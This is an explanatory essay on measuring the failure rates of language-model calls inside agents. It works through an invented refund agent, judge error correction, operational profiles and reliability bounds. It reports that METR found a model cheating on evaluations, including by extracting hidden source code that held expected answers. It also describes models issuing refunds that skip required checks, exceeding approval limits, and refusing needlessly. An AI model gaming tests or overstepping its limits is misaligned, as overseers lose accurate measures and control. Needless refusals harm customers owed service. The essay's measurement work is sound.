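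Stafford and McGregor planned a reliability experiment in which they would assemble 30 programs from audio components and run each program 100 times. They would make every component fail at random at a preset rate, whatever its input. They fully expected good predictions because of this design. But the design removes the problem that data sheets are supposed to solve, because a component that fails at the same rate on every input has the same failure rate for every buyer.

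*A component-based approach for assessing reliability of compound software* (Kristiansen, 2011) reports that researchers had successful methods for single components, but that no method had "proved fully successful" at predicting a system's reliability from data on its components. Most approaches also ignored the tendency of components to fail together. A buyer who calculates a system's failure rate from a data sheet therefore has no established margin of error to add to it.

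### Certifying the parts or the finished system

Some engineers use component figures only for planning and test the finished system separately. This approach grew out of Cleanroom, a development method that includes statistical testing. Poore, Mills and Mutchler (1993) follow it in *Planning and Certifying Software*. They represent a system as a network of components, with a reliability for each component and a probability that control will pass along each connection. They use these values to calculate the system's reliability and how sensitive it is to each component.

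The designer can then estimate the effect of a change before making it. If every refund needs one refund call and one letter call, and failures are independent, at least one call fails for about 0.79% of refunds. A perfect letter call would reduce this to 0.33%, while a perfect refund call would reduce it only to 0.46%. This suggests that the shop should improve the letter call first, unless wrong refunds cost more than bad letters.

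Poore and colleagues accept much rougher evidence about components than Hamlet and colleagues do. They let the designer rely on the supplier's reputation, the development method or records of field use, because the only decision at this stage is whether to use the component, and a moderate error often won't change it. They require a more accurate estimate of the finished system's reliability, so they certify the system by running it on randomly selected cases that represent its intended use.

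This approach also seems safer for the refund agent. A test of the whole agent includes the connecting code and the effect of one call on the next, so nobody has to model them. But the test cases represent the shop's customers, so the marketplace can't use the shop's certificate. The data sheet was meant to avoid this problem, and it would still help the marketplace decide whether the agent is worth testing.

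The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University tried to connect component certification and system prediction more closely. In its programme, which Wallnau describes in *A Technology for Predictable Assembly from Certifiable Components* (2003), a component is certifiable if independent third parties can measure or verify the properties needed for a prediction. The prediction method determines which properties to certify. The development tools should also ensure that an assembly satisfies the prediction's assumptions. For the refund agent, such a tool might block a message that belongs to none of the tested classes. Wallnau concentrates on prediction and leaves the details of certifiable components to a later report.

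Stafford and McGregor, who worked on the same programme, considered three formats for a data sheet. The supplier could give a single reliability with the usage profile behind it, or several reliabilities for different modes of use. Or it could publish information about the paths through the component, so that buyers could calculate their own figure. Whatever the format, Stafford and McGregor require the supplier to state what it counted as a failure. Otherwise a supplier might count only badly formatted responses, while the shop assumes the rate includes wrong sums.

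### A specimen data sheet

A data sheet for the refund call could begin with the conditions under which its figures hold. Everything in it is invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Exact versions of the model, prompt and tool definitions; sampling settings, filters, provider and routing |
| Requirement | Right tool, right order and the sum due under the attached refund policy, in the fixed format |
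| Permitted inputs | One customer message in English, of up to 2,000 words, with a complete order record |
| Class C | More than four earlier messages, an earlier decision by a clerk, or a partial payment on record |
| Class B | More than one open order, and none of the conditions for class C |
| Class A | All other permitted inputs |
| Source of test messages | Customer mail from three shops that sell household goods; in each class, 75% full sentences and 25% fragments |
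| Exclusions | Messages written to deceive the model |

The rules for sorting messages into classes use only facts that a program can look up, so the supplier and the buyer will put a given message in the same class. The supplier then reports the failure rate for each class and the distribution of responses.

| Class | Failure rate, all test messages | Full sentences | Fragments | Full refunds | Part refunds | Refusals |
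|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| B | 1% | 0.67% | 2% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| C | 8% | 6.67% | 12% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

A real data sheet would also need an upper confidence bound for every failure rate, because the supplier can test only a limited number of messages. The last three columns are useful only to buyers who sort their letters the same way.

A buyer can use the separate rates for full sentences and fragments to adjust for how its customers write. If 80% of the marketplace's messages in every class are fragments, the class rates become 0.21%, 1.73% and 10.93%. The marketplace's overall failure rate is then 2.8%, compared with the 1.95% it would calculate from the first column alone.

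## Defining the call, its failures and who judges them

The specimen data sheet has one line for the configuration and one for the requirement. An assessor needs both in enough detail that two people reading the same response will agree on whether it failed. Zhao treats this agreement as an open research question, because assessors who interpret a requirement differently may measure different things.

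### Fixing the configuration

The shop can copy the prompt, the tool definitions and the sampling settings from its own program. The provider controls the rest of the configuration. Zhao's list for a hosted service includes filters, caching and routing (the provider's choice of which machine or model answers a request).

Even the software that runs the model can affect its results. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, used a model with 14 billion parameters to look for mistakes in the records of a simulated support agent. For four types of mistake, the text the model read contained no trace of the mistake, so an alarm could only be a guess. The model raised an alarm in 34% to 76% of these cases, depending on the type. With the same prompt on a newer version of the software, the range was 20% to 26%. An assessor should therefore also record the software version, or state that the provider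 does not disclose it. A precise record also helps people notice later changes that make the measured rate out of date.

Zhao gives separate version numbers to the judge and to the rubric, the written rules for judging responses. If the shop starts counting impolite letters as failures, the measured rate will rise even though the service has not changed.

### The history as part of the input

A single call can be assessed on its own, even though earlier steps in an agent influence later ones. The model in the refund agent keeps no memory, so earlier steps can affect it only through the text that the program sends. The conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and any retrieved policy text are all part of x, the input in the formula for the failure rate. A call that answers a customer's eleventh message can therefore be assessed like any other call, though its input is long.

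The assessor then judges each response against the input that the model received. An earlier call might pick the wrong order, and the program might copy that order's number into the next input. The next call still succeeds if it handles that order correctly, unless the requirement includes checking the number, so the mistake counts as one failure instead of two. The end of a call is also clear, because a call needs only a time limit after which a missing response counts as a failure, while Zhao's billing conversation needs rules for customers who give up or never stop writing.

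This approach fails when something outside the input affects the response. A cache may return the response it stored for a similar-looking request, even if the shop has since changed its policy. Routing may send the request to a different model. Server load can change how many requests are processed together in a batch. Batch size can change the rounding in the arithmetic, which occasionally changes the choice between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists caching, truncating long inputs and falling back to weaker models as cost-saving measures that can make responses worse without triggering an alert. It compiles known problems and does not measure how often they occur.

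The assessor can remove some of these influences by switching off the cache or paying for a fixed model version. To account for the others, the assessor has to spread test calls over the same hours and days as real use. Suppose the provider sends a tenth of the shop's calls to a cheaper model at busy times, and that model fails on 2% of them. If the usual model fails on 0.33% of the rest, the shop's failure rate is 0.50%, but an assessor who runs all the tests at night, when the provider is not busy, will report 0.33%.

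### Kinds of failure

The examples in this table come from the invented refund agent.

| Kind of failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No response | The request times out | The program notices at once |
| Malformed output | The tool call lacks a closing bracket | The program notices at once |
| Wrong tool | The model looks up the order again instead of issuing the refund | Compare with the correct tool call |
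| Wrong argument | The model refunds €36 instead of €24 | Compare with the correct sum |
| False statement | The letter promises a voucher that the shop does not offer | Someone who knows the policy reads the letter |
| Unauthorised action | The model refunds €400, although the policy requires a clerk's approval above €200 | Compare with the limits in the policy |
| Needless refusal | The model rejects the claim for the broken glasses | Compare with the correct decision |

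One response can fit several rows, so the assessor needs a rule for counting it once, for example under the most serious kind of failure. The list should also leave out causes, because the assessor can't see them in a response. Vinay's fifteen failure modes include causes such as ambiguous prompts and lost conversation history. If the program drops the customer's first message, the visible failure may be a wrong sum or a false statement.

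Needless refusals are easy to miss because nothing visibly goes wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from τ²-Bench, a public test of customer service agents. A user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The benchmark counted this as a success because the database had not changed and the scoring rules did not explicitly require a return.

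### Failed calls and failed tasks

A call can fail without causing the task to fail. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, a correct agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy and checks eligibility before it refunds anything. Mohammadi inserted a single mistake into each correct run. Of the 300 resulting runs, 175 still ended with the right refund or a correct handover to a human. One such mistake was skipping the eligibility check for a customer who was eligible anyway. The proportion is not an estimate for real agents, because Mohammadi chose the mix of mistakes, with 50 of each of six types. The criterion for a correct ending also doesn't cover the text of the reply, so a run with an invented promise to the customer counts among the 175. The surrounding program can also keep a failed call from causing a task failure, for example by repeating a request that produced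 a malformed tool call.

A task can fail even when every call meets its requirement. Suppose the customer reports her broken glasses by email and again in the shop's chat, and the program handles both messages at the same time. Each call's input shows an unpaid claim for €24, so each response correctly refunds €24, and the customer receives €48. A better model would not help, because the fault is in the program, which should have locked the order during the first refund.

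### Severity

Zhao's example of a reliability claim covers only failures of severity 3 or higher in a billing conversation. These might include giving materially wrong billing guidance, disclosing private account information and falsely reporting that the dispute is resolved. An awkward phrase would be less severe. The refund call could use four severity levels, again with invented rates.

| Level | Responses at this level | Failure rate |
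|---|---|---|
| 1 | No response, malformed output or a harmless extra look-up | 0.20% |
| 2 | Needless refusal or handover | 0.08% |
| 3 | A payment that is wrong by up to €50 | 0.045% |
| 4 | A payment that is wrong by more than €50, or to the wrong person | 0.005% |

The total failure rate is still 0.33%, but only one call in 2,000 fails at level 3 or higher. A shop that worries mainly about money could ask for a certificate covering only those levels.

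The surrounding system affects how severe a failure is even more than it affects whether a call has failed. The wrong sum of €36 causes no loss if a later rule blocks the payment. The table therefore defines levels 3 and 4 by the size of the error in the response, which an assessor can see without knowing what happened next. The builder can then work out the likely loss from the program's safeguards.

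### Right results by forbidden means

The requirement must also cover responses that reach the right result by breaking the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such responses when estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

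| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several informative long tasks.

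A failure rate per call would usually change less, but the same choice arises. Suppose a test of 10,000 refund calls produces 33 wrong responses and 20 others in which the model refunds the right sum without waiting for a required eligibility check. The failure rate is 0.33% if the 20 count as successes and 0.53% if they count as failures. Discarding them also gives 0.33% and hides that the model sometimes ignores the check. The assessor has to decide how to count such cases before the test, when nobody yet knows which choice will give the lower rate.

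### What an imperfect judge reports

The procedure that decides whether a response failed is called the oracle. At the refund site, a clerk can write down the correct tool call for each test message, and a program can compare it with the model's response. Letters vary too much for this, so a person or another model has to read them. Any of these oracles can make mistakes. Zhao notes that human participants in Zhou and colleagues' comparison overlooked some errors, particularly on difficult questions.

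Suppose a judge catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of good responses. Of 10,000 calls with a true failure rate of 0.33%, 33 fail and the judge catches about 31 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 9,967 good responses. The observed failure rate is therefore 0.81%, about two and a half times the true rate, and most of the flagged responses are good.

Let d be the detection rate and f the false-flag rate. The observed rate is

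r = p · d + (1 − p) · f,

and solving for the true failure rate p gives

p = (r − f) / (d − f).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in this form for the failure rates of language models. The correction requires d to be larger than f, which means the judge does better than guessing.

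*Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how the same relation converts a limit on the failure rate into a limit on the flag rate. To claim that fewer than 0.5% of calls fail, the assessor has to show that this judge would flag fewer than 0.97% of them.

### Errors in the judge's own rates

The correction is exact only if the assessor knows d and f exactly, but in practice the assessor estimates them from responses that people have also judged. The next table applies the correction to an observed rate of 0.812% with slightly different values of d and f.

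| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-flag rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 0.33% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.35% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.31% |
| 95% | 0.4% | 0.44% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.22% |
| 95% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-flag rate changes the result by a third, because that rate applies to all 9,967 good responses. The detection rate applies only to the 33 failed ones, so even an error of five points there hardly matters.

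Measuring a false-flag rate that precisely takes many human judgements. If the judge flags 5 of 1,000 good responses, the estimate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to 0.69%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from a limited test sample.

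Lee and colleagues also compare two ways of using the same number of human judgements: measuring the failure rate directly, or calibrating a model judge that then reads an unlimited number of responses. For the judge in this example, direct measurement is better by their formula, because the judge-based estimate has about 1.7 times the variance. The judge would do better only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.28% of good responses, which is below the failure rate. Model judges compare more favourably when failures are common, but none of the seven that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses, beat direct human judgement. GPT-4.1-mini did beat it on an easier benchmark.

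Borrowing d and f from another assessment saves human work but may make the correction wrong. The correction still works if the share of failures differs, provided that the judge's error rate on good responses and its error rate on failed responses are each the same as in that assessment. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls this assumption judge invariance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that these rates generally cannot be carried over from one agent to another, because they can depend on what the judge reads.

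Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of good responses in class A, 1% in class B and 8% in class C. Its average error rate on good responses is 0.5% at the shop but almost 2% at the marketplace, where difficult messages are more common. If the marketplace uses the shop's 0.5% in the correction, it estimates its failure rate at 3.5% when the true rate is 1.95%.

### Measured errors of model judges

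Mohammadi's experiment measured both error rates for judges of a refund agent, using 300 runs with an inserted mistake and 100 correct runs.

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, judging the final reply | 61% | 33% |
| The same model, reading and checking each step | 86% | 0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, reading and checking each step | 99% | 100% |

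The smallest model looks excellent on the faulty runs alone, but it flagged nearly every run, so the correction cannot be used with it. The best judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but that is too few runs to establish a rate. Mohammadi calculates that its true false-flag rate could be as high as 3.6%, about eleven times the refund call's failure rate. This judge also had trouble with letters. When Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to correct replies, the judge always flagged one of the promises but flagged the other three in only one of 42 cases.

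Stronger models may do better than these small ones, but the published error rates are still high for this purpose. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which compares judges of agents that operate phones, the best judge reached an accuracy of 90.9%. The success rates it gave 24 agents closely followed those from human judges, so it would be useful for ranking agents. But an error rate of about 9% is far too high for measuring a failure rate of 0.33%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two comments in scientific reviews were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-flag rate of 3.2%. That task is quite different from checking refunds, so the figures are only a rough guide to the error rates to expect here.

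A judge can also notice a failure that is then left out of the verdict. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or the order confirmation. Its scoring form had no category for these problems, so 113 of the notes went under "brand voice", and the gate never read the form. The gate therefore missed the defects largely because the judge's findings never reached it. This evidence comes from only one company's system, but it shows that an assessor has to test the whole path from reading a response to recording a verdict.

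Zhang and colleagues also found that their judge tended to miss defects that it could detect only by comparing several turns. One customer asked for the price of a coffee, asked two questions about caffeine, and then told the agent to confirm the order. A judge that reads only the last turn cannot determine which order the customer meant. The judge should read the whole conversation history, since it is part of the call's input.

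### Errors in tests and scoring rules

Fixed tests and rules also produce wrong verdicts. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review agents' results on four benchmarks of tool use. The experts disagreed with 92 of 496 official verdicts, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it scores a task | Verdicts that experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database state and checks of the reply | 9.8% |
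| MCP-Atlas | A model compares claims | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Function calls and simulator state | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges success | 30.5% |

A precise scoring rule can encode a wrong answer. In one task described by Vaghasiya and colleagues, a user cancelled two flight bookings and asked what the others would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the rule searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Vaghasiya and colleagues place this flight example in the retail part of τ²-Bench, which suggests some carelessness in their records. They also offer a competing benchmark, but anyone can check the arithmetic in this example.

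They also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The score varied partly because the agent acted differently from run to run, and partly because the judge writes new scoring criteria for each task on every run.

Programming benchmarks use hidden tests to decide whether a model's code solves a problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI selected problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the audited problems. For example, one test required a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected difficult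 problems, but the roughly 82 defective problems make up 16.4% of all 500. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so defective tests could explain much of the remaining 19.1%. As models improve, errors in the tests account for a growing share of recorded failures.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. An AI-assisted review judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests rejected correct code, and others accepted incomplete solutions. A model may still pass a task with an unfair test, so the share of broken tasks is not a false-flag rate. The two totals differ by 49 tasks, so the result of even a careful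 audit depends partly on how the tasks are reviewed.

### Reviewing the flagged responses

For the refund call, people can remove most of the false-flag problem by reviewing every response the judge flags, about 81 out of 10,000. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm about 31 failures and clear the other 50. The calculation then no longer depends on the false-flag rate, leaving only the judge's missed failures to account for.

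The assessor can estimate the detection rate by planting failures. Suppose a program changes the sum in 200 correct tool calls and the judge flags 190 of them. The detection rate is 95%, with a confidence interval from about 91% to 98%. Dividing the 31 confirmed failures by these limits gives a failure rate between 0.32% and 0.34%. This range does not account for chance in which calls failed. Planted failures also may not resemble real ones. Mohammadi warns that the mix of mistakes inserted in the support desk experiment differed from the mix an agent makes itself.

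Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged responses is a check that does not depend on planted failures. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends auditing random samples with known selection probabilities, although its method has not yet been tested with live model judges. The sample must be large when failures are rare. If reviewers read 1,000 unflagged responses and find no failures, up to about 0.3% of the unflagged responses could still be failures, at 95% confidence. Failures at that upper limit would almost double the shop's estimated failure rate.

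## Finding out which inputs reach the call

To use a data sheet, a buyer must know what share of its calls falls in each class. The usual method for finding these shares comes from John Musa. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes a systematic way to determine how customers will use a system, so that developers can put most of their effort into the most common uses. If testing has to stop early, those uses will have been tested the most.

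The operational profile lists the jobs a system does, called operations, with a probability for each. In an example from Musa (1999) about a telephone service, 18% of operations are answered voice calls without a pager, 17% are unanswered voice calls without a pager, and 15% are faxes. To draw up the list, engineers first identify everything that can start an operation. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999) names users, external systems such as the telephone network, and the system itself.

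In an agent, the system itself starts nearly all the model calls. A customer's email may lead to one refund call or to ten.

### Counting calls instead of customers

The mix of calls at a call site can therefore differ from the mix of customers who write to the shop. For example, a difficult case may return to the refund call several times as the customer answers questions and sends photographs.

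| Case | Customers | Refund calls for each | Refund calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Several orders | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Long or contradictory history | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 944 | | 1,000 |

The calls have the familiar 90/8/2 mix, which gives a failure rate of 0.33%. Counting customers instead of calls would put only 0.4% of them in class C and give a rate of 0.17%, about half the correct value.

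To count calls, the program has to save each input exactly as it sends it to the model, because the customer's message alone does not show how many orders or earlier messages came with it. Each record also needs the call site, the time, the configuration and the call's place in the conversation. Zhao recommends preserving the boundaries and order of conversations, which an assessor will need to work out how far calls depend on one another. The log should include calls that timed out, because long inputs may time out more often, and leaving them out would make class C look too small.

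The shop can then run the supplier's sorting program on the records and count the results. If 10 of 500 recorded calls belong to class C, the true share of class C could be from about 1% to 3.7%, at 95% confidence, and its contribution to the failure rate from 0.08% to 0.29%. With 200 out of 10,000, the share is between 1.7% and 2.3%, and the contribution between 0.14% and 0.18%. These ranges treat the calls as independent, so they are too narrow if a few customers account for most of class C. They also leave out seasonal changes, because calls recorded in June include no Christmas returns, no matter how many calls the shop records.

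### Coverage gaps and privacy

A guide to software testing from the National Academies Press requires the description of a population to include "the infrequent and exceptional as well as the common and typical". A log may lack some exceptional inputs. Suppose the shop accepts gift vouchers, but none of its 10,000 recorded refund calls involves one. At 95% confidence, such calls could still make up to 0.03% of the total. Even if the model failed on all of them, the overall failure rate would rise only from 0.33% to 0.36%. But those failures could send large sums to the wrong people, and they would be six times as common as all the level 4 failures in the severity table. The shop should therefore list the gap and write some voucher test cases.

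Zhao suggests collecting extra examples of rare but serious requests, as long as the analysis accounts for how the assessor selected them. If the shop adds 100 voucher messages to its test set, it must not count them when it estimates how often customers use vouchers.

Customer mail contains names, addresses and sometimes medical details, so the shop may have to delete it after a few months. The shop can keep the class counts, which are enough to update the profile, but it cannot test a model on counts. Replacing names with placeholders keeps the messages usable but changes the inputs, and a model may respond differently to "[NAME]" than to a name. Customers who refuse to let the shop store their messages may write about different things from those who agree.

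### Before the agent has customers

A new agent has no calls to record yet. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with protection systems, which rarely have to act, but a safety analysis of the plant tells them how often to expect each kind of incident. Bishop describes this in *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto* as one of "certain highly constrained situations" in which an input profile can be defined. A shop deploying a new agent has no comparable analysis of its customers.

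The shop does have the old mail that its clerks answered. This is probably the best available source of inputs for the first call in each conversation, although people may write differently to a program than to a clerk. For later calls, the shop can run the whole agent on the old messages, with staff or another model playing the customers, and record the inputs that the program produces. It can also release the agent to a small number of customers and have a clerk approve every payment.

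At this stage the shop can only give ranges. When nobody can defend exact frequencies, Zhao recommends using a set of plausible profiles. Suppose the shop expects class B to make up 5% to 12% of calls, class C 1% to 5%, and class A the rest. The failure rate is then lowest, at 0.22%, when the mix is 94% A, 5% B and 1% C, and highest, at 0.60%, when it is 83% A, 12% B and 5% C. Because the rate is a weighted sum, its extremes always occur at the corners of such a set, so the shop has to check only a few mixes.

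Published usage data could supply the weights for a general chat service, but they are less suited to agents. They describe what people ask a chat product, while most inputs inside an agent are texts that a program has assembled. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an OpenAI report on the use of ChatGPT as the most comprehensive data on how groups of users employ it. They also mention Clio, a privacy-focused tool from Anthropic that gathers statistics on the tasks people do with AI. A shop that learned from such statistics that 3% of conversations concern shopping would still not know how many of its refund calls include a partial payment. Statistics on conversations also don't show how many calls each conversation causes inside an agent, or what the tools returned.

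### How the system changes its own inputs

A running agent's own behaviour affects the profile. TMAP, a software testing method, allows for this with history classes, which describe what has already happened to a system (*Statistical usage, Operational profiles and Load profiles*). Each event usually moves the system into another class. For example, when the refund agent requests a photograph, the case moves into the class of cases waiting for a photograph, and the next input will probably contain one.

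Suppose the agent has another call site that collects details before the refund call. Customers complain about long lists of questions, so the shop rewrites that site's prompt to ask one question at a time. Conversations become longer, so more of them have over four earlier messages, which puts them in class C. The mix at the refund site moves from 90/8/2 to 80/10/10.

| Class | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 calls before | Failures per 10,000 calls after |
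|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 9 | 8 |
| B | 1% | 8 | 10 |
| C | 8% | 16 | 80 |
| All calls | | 33 | 98 |

The failure rate rises from 0.33% to 0.98%, although nobody has changed the refund prompt or the model. The programmer who changed the other prompt may not know that the refund call has a certified rate.

Tools and stopping rules can have the same effect. If a new order search returns two possible orders where the old one returned only the best match, a class A call becomes a class B call. If the program now hands every conversation to a clerk after twelve messages instead of six, the model receives longer histories. Retries also tend to send the harder inputs back to the model.

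The shop will notice such changes only if it keeps counting. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) proposes continued counting for self-driving cars. Each car counts how often it meets each class of driving situation, and the manufacturer adds the counts from all cars to a central profile. If the new profile raises the estimated risk above a limit, the manufacturer runs more tests in the classes that matter most. Pooling the counts makes the profile more accurate sooner. A supplier could likewise collect class counts from many shops without seeing their customers' messages.

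But a running total reacts slowly to a sudden change. If the shop has counted 100,000 calls at the old mix and then adds 10,000 at the new one, class C makes up only 2.7% of the total. The calculated failure rate is 0.39%, although the current rate is 0.98%. Restarting the count after every change to the program would avoid this.

Pooling can also hide differences between buyers. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, splits the operational profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile to reduce the variation among customers to a set of environments that a company can test. A supplier of refund models might similarly define a few typical businesses, such as a small shop and a marketplace, and keep separate counts for each.

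### Replaying old calls with a new model

A team that wants to change models can send its recorded inputs to the new model and have the responses judged. This replay is inexpensive and uses real messages. It correctly measures how the new model handles the inputs the old model received, but the new model will receive different inputs once it is in use.

Suppose the new model fails half as often in every class, with rates of 0.05%, 0.5% and 4%. On the old 90/8/2 mix, the replay gives a failure rate of 0.17%. But the new model is also more cautious and often asks the customer another question before it decides. These questions have no effect in the replay, because the next recorded input still contains what the old model wrote. In real use the customers answer, the histories grow, and the mix moves to 80/10/10. The failure rate becomes 0.49%, about three times the replay's result and higher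 than the old model's 0.33%.

The class rates may change too. A long history of short, clear questions could be easier to handle than the quarrels that used to fill class C. The replay can't reveal this because the old log contains no such histories.

The first call in each conversation is less of a problem, since its input contains nothing a model wrote. For later calls, the new model has to run in the whole agent so that its responses affect later inputs. Simulated customers allow this without risk to real ones, but their replies may be more patient and orderly than real replies. Giving the new model a small share of real conversations is more reliable. Running it silently beside the old model does not solve the problem, because the old model's responses still determine the next input.

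### Testing one mix and claiming for another

An assessor does not have to test in the same proportions as real use. One alternative is stratified sampling, which means choosing a fixed number of test calls nᵢ in each class and then weighting the observed class rates by the true shares. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the result, is

SE = √( Σ hᵢ² · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ ).

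A class therefore needs many tests if it is common or if its outcomes vary a lot. For a fixed total, the error is smallest when nᵢ is proportional to hᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), a rule called Neyman allocation. The table compares three ways of using 1,000 test calls. The last column shows the error when the marketplace reweights the same results to its own 50/30/20 mix.

| Choice of test calls | Calls in A, B and C | Standard error for the shop | Standard error for the marketplace |
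|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample at the shop | About 900, 80 and 20 | 0.18 points | About 1.3 points |
| Equal numbers per class | 333 each | 0.16 points | 0.35 points |
| Best allocation for the shop | 680, 190 and 130 | 0.13 points | 0.53 points |

The shop's rate is 0.33%, so even the smallest of these errors is large by comparison. Still, a plain random sample would need about 1,900 calls to match the best allocation. To find that allocation, the assessor needs rough class rates in advance, for example from a pilot test. If the pilot shows no failures in class A, the rule assigns that class no tests, so the assessor should set a minimum number of tests for every class.

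Zhao describes a more general version called importance sampling. The assessor picks out inputs that are likely to fail, tests them more often than they occur in use, and then gives their results less weight to compensate. The estimate is right on average if the assessor knows how likely each input was to be tested and how likely it is to occur in use. A search for failures can then also help measure reliability.

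Reweighting can waste most of a sample. The marketplace has ten times the shop's share of class C calls, so each of the 20 class C results in the shop's random sample has to count tenfold. The 1,000 results then give the marketplace no more precision than about 120 calls drawn at random from its own traffic. A common formula for this effective sample size uses only the weights w of the individual results:

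n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The formula gives 294 here, which is too optimistic. It assumes that outcomes vary equally in all classes, but the largest weights belong to class C, where outcomes vary most.

Weighting cannot make up for a class that nobody tested. If the shop's sample contained no class C calls and the marketplace scaled up the other two classes, it would calculate a failure rate of 0.44% instead of 1.95%. Without any assumption about class C, the marketplace could conclude only that its overall failure rate lies between 0.35% and 20.35%. The same problem can occur inside a class. If all the tested class A messages are in full sentences, the marketplace learns nothing about fragments by giving those messages more weight.

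### Carrying an upper bound to a new mix

A certificate states an upper bound, which must be calculated differently from an estimate. In *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, Wohlin points out that usage changes when a system gains new services or its users change their behaviour, and that repeating all the tests each time would be expensive.

One solution is to look at which parts of the code the tests exercised. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, starts with a program that contains N faults and has run T tests, with programmers repairing each fault as soon as it causes a failure. Faults that cause frequent failures have probably gone by then, and the rare ones contribute little. The probability that the next test fails is therefore below N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For a new profile, Bishop multiplies this bound by

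S = Σ (q′(j) / q(j)) · (L(j) / L),

where q(j) and q′(j) are the average number of times code segment j runs per execution under the old and new profiles, and L(j)/L is the segment's share of the program's length.

Suppose a program has a common section and two branches, all of equal length, and 99% of the tests take the first branch. If real use splits evenly between the branches, the bound rises 17-fold. If the tests had split evenly, no later change in the split would have raised it. Bishop calls such a test profile "fair". In an experiment with a reactor protection program, the bound rose by a factor of 346 when the tests used mostly central values and later inputs were mostly extreme, and by a factor of about 6 when the two were swapped. Bishop also used the measured failure rates of known faults in two programs to calculate the effect of changing profiles, and the results stayed below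 the bounds.

This method suits the program around the model better than the model itself. A language model performs much the same computation for a plain request as for a contradictory one, so counting code segments would not distinguish the two. And no one repairs a separate fault in the model after each failed test.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use classes of input instead, which works for any component. Their method needs a test without failures. Such a result does not rule out failures in any one class, but it limits how high all the class rates can be together. To a close approximation, the rates still compatible with it satisfy

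Σ nᵢpᵢ ≤ ln(1/α),

where 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 3. The highest overall rate within this limit occurs when all the failures are in the class with the fewest tests for its share of real use. This gives

upper bound = max(hᵢ / nᵢ) · ln(1/α).

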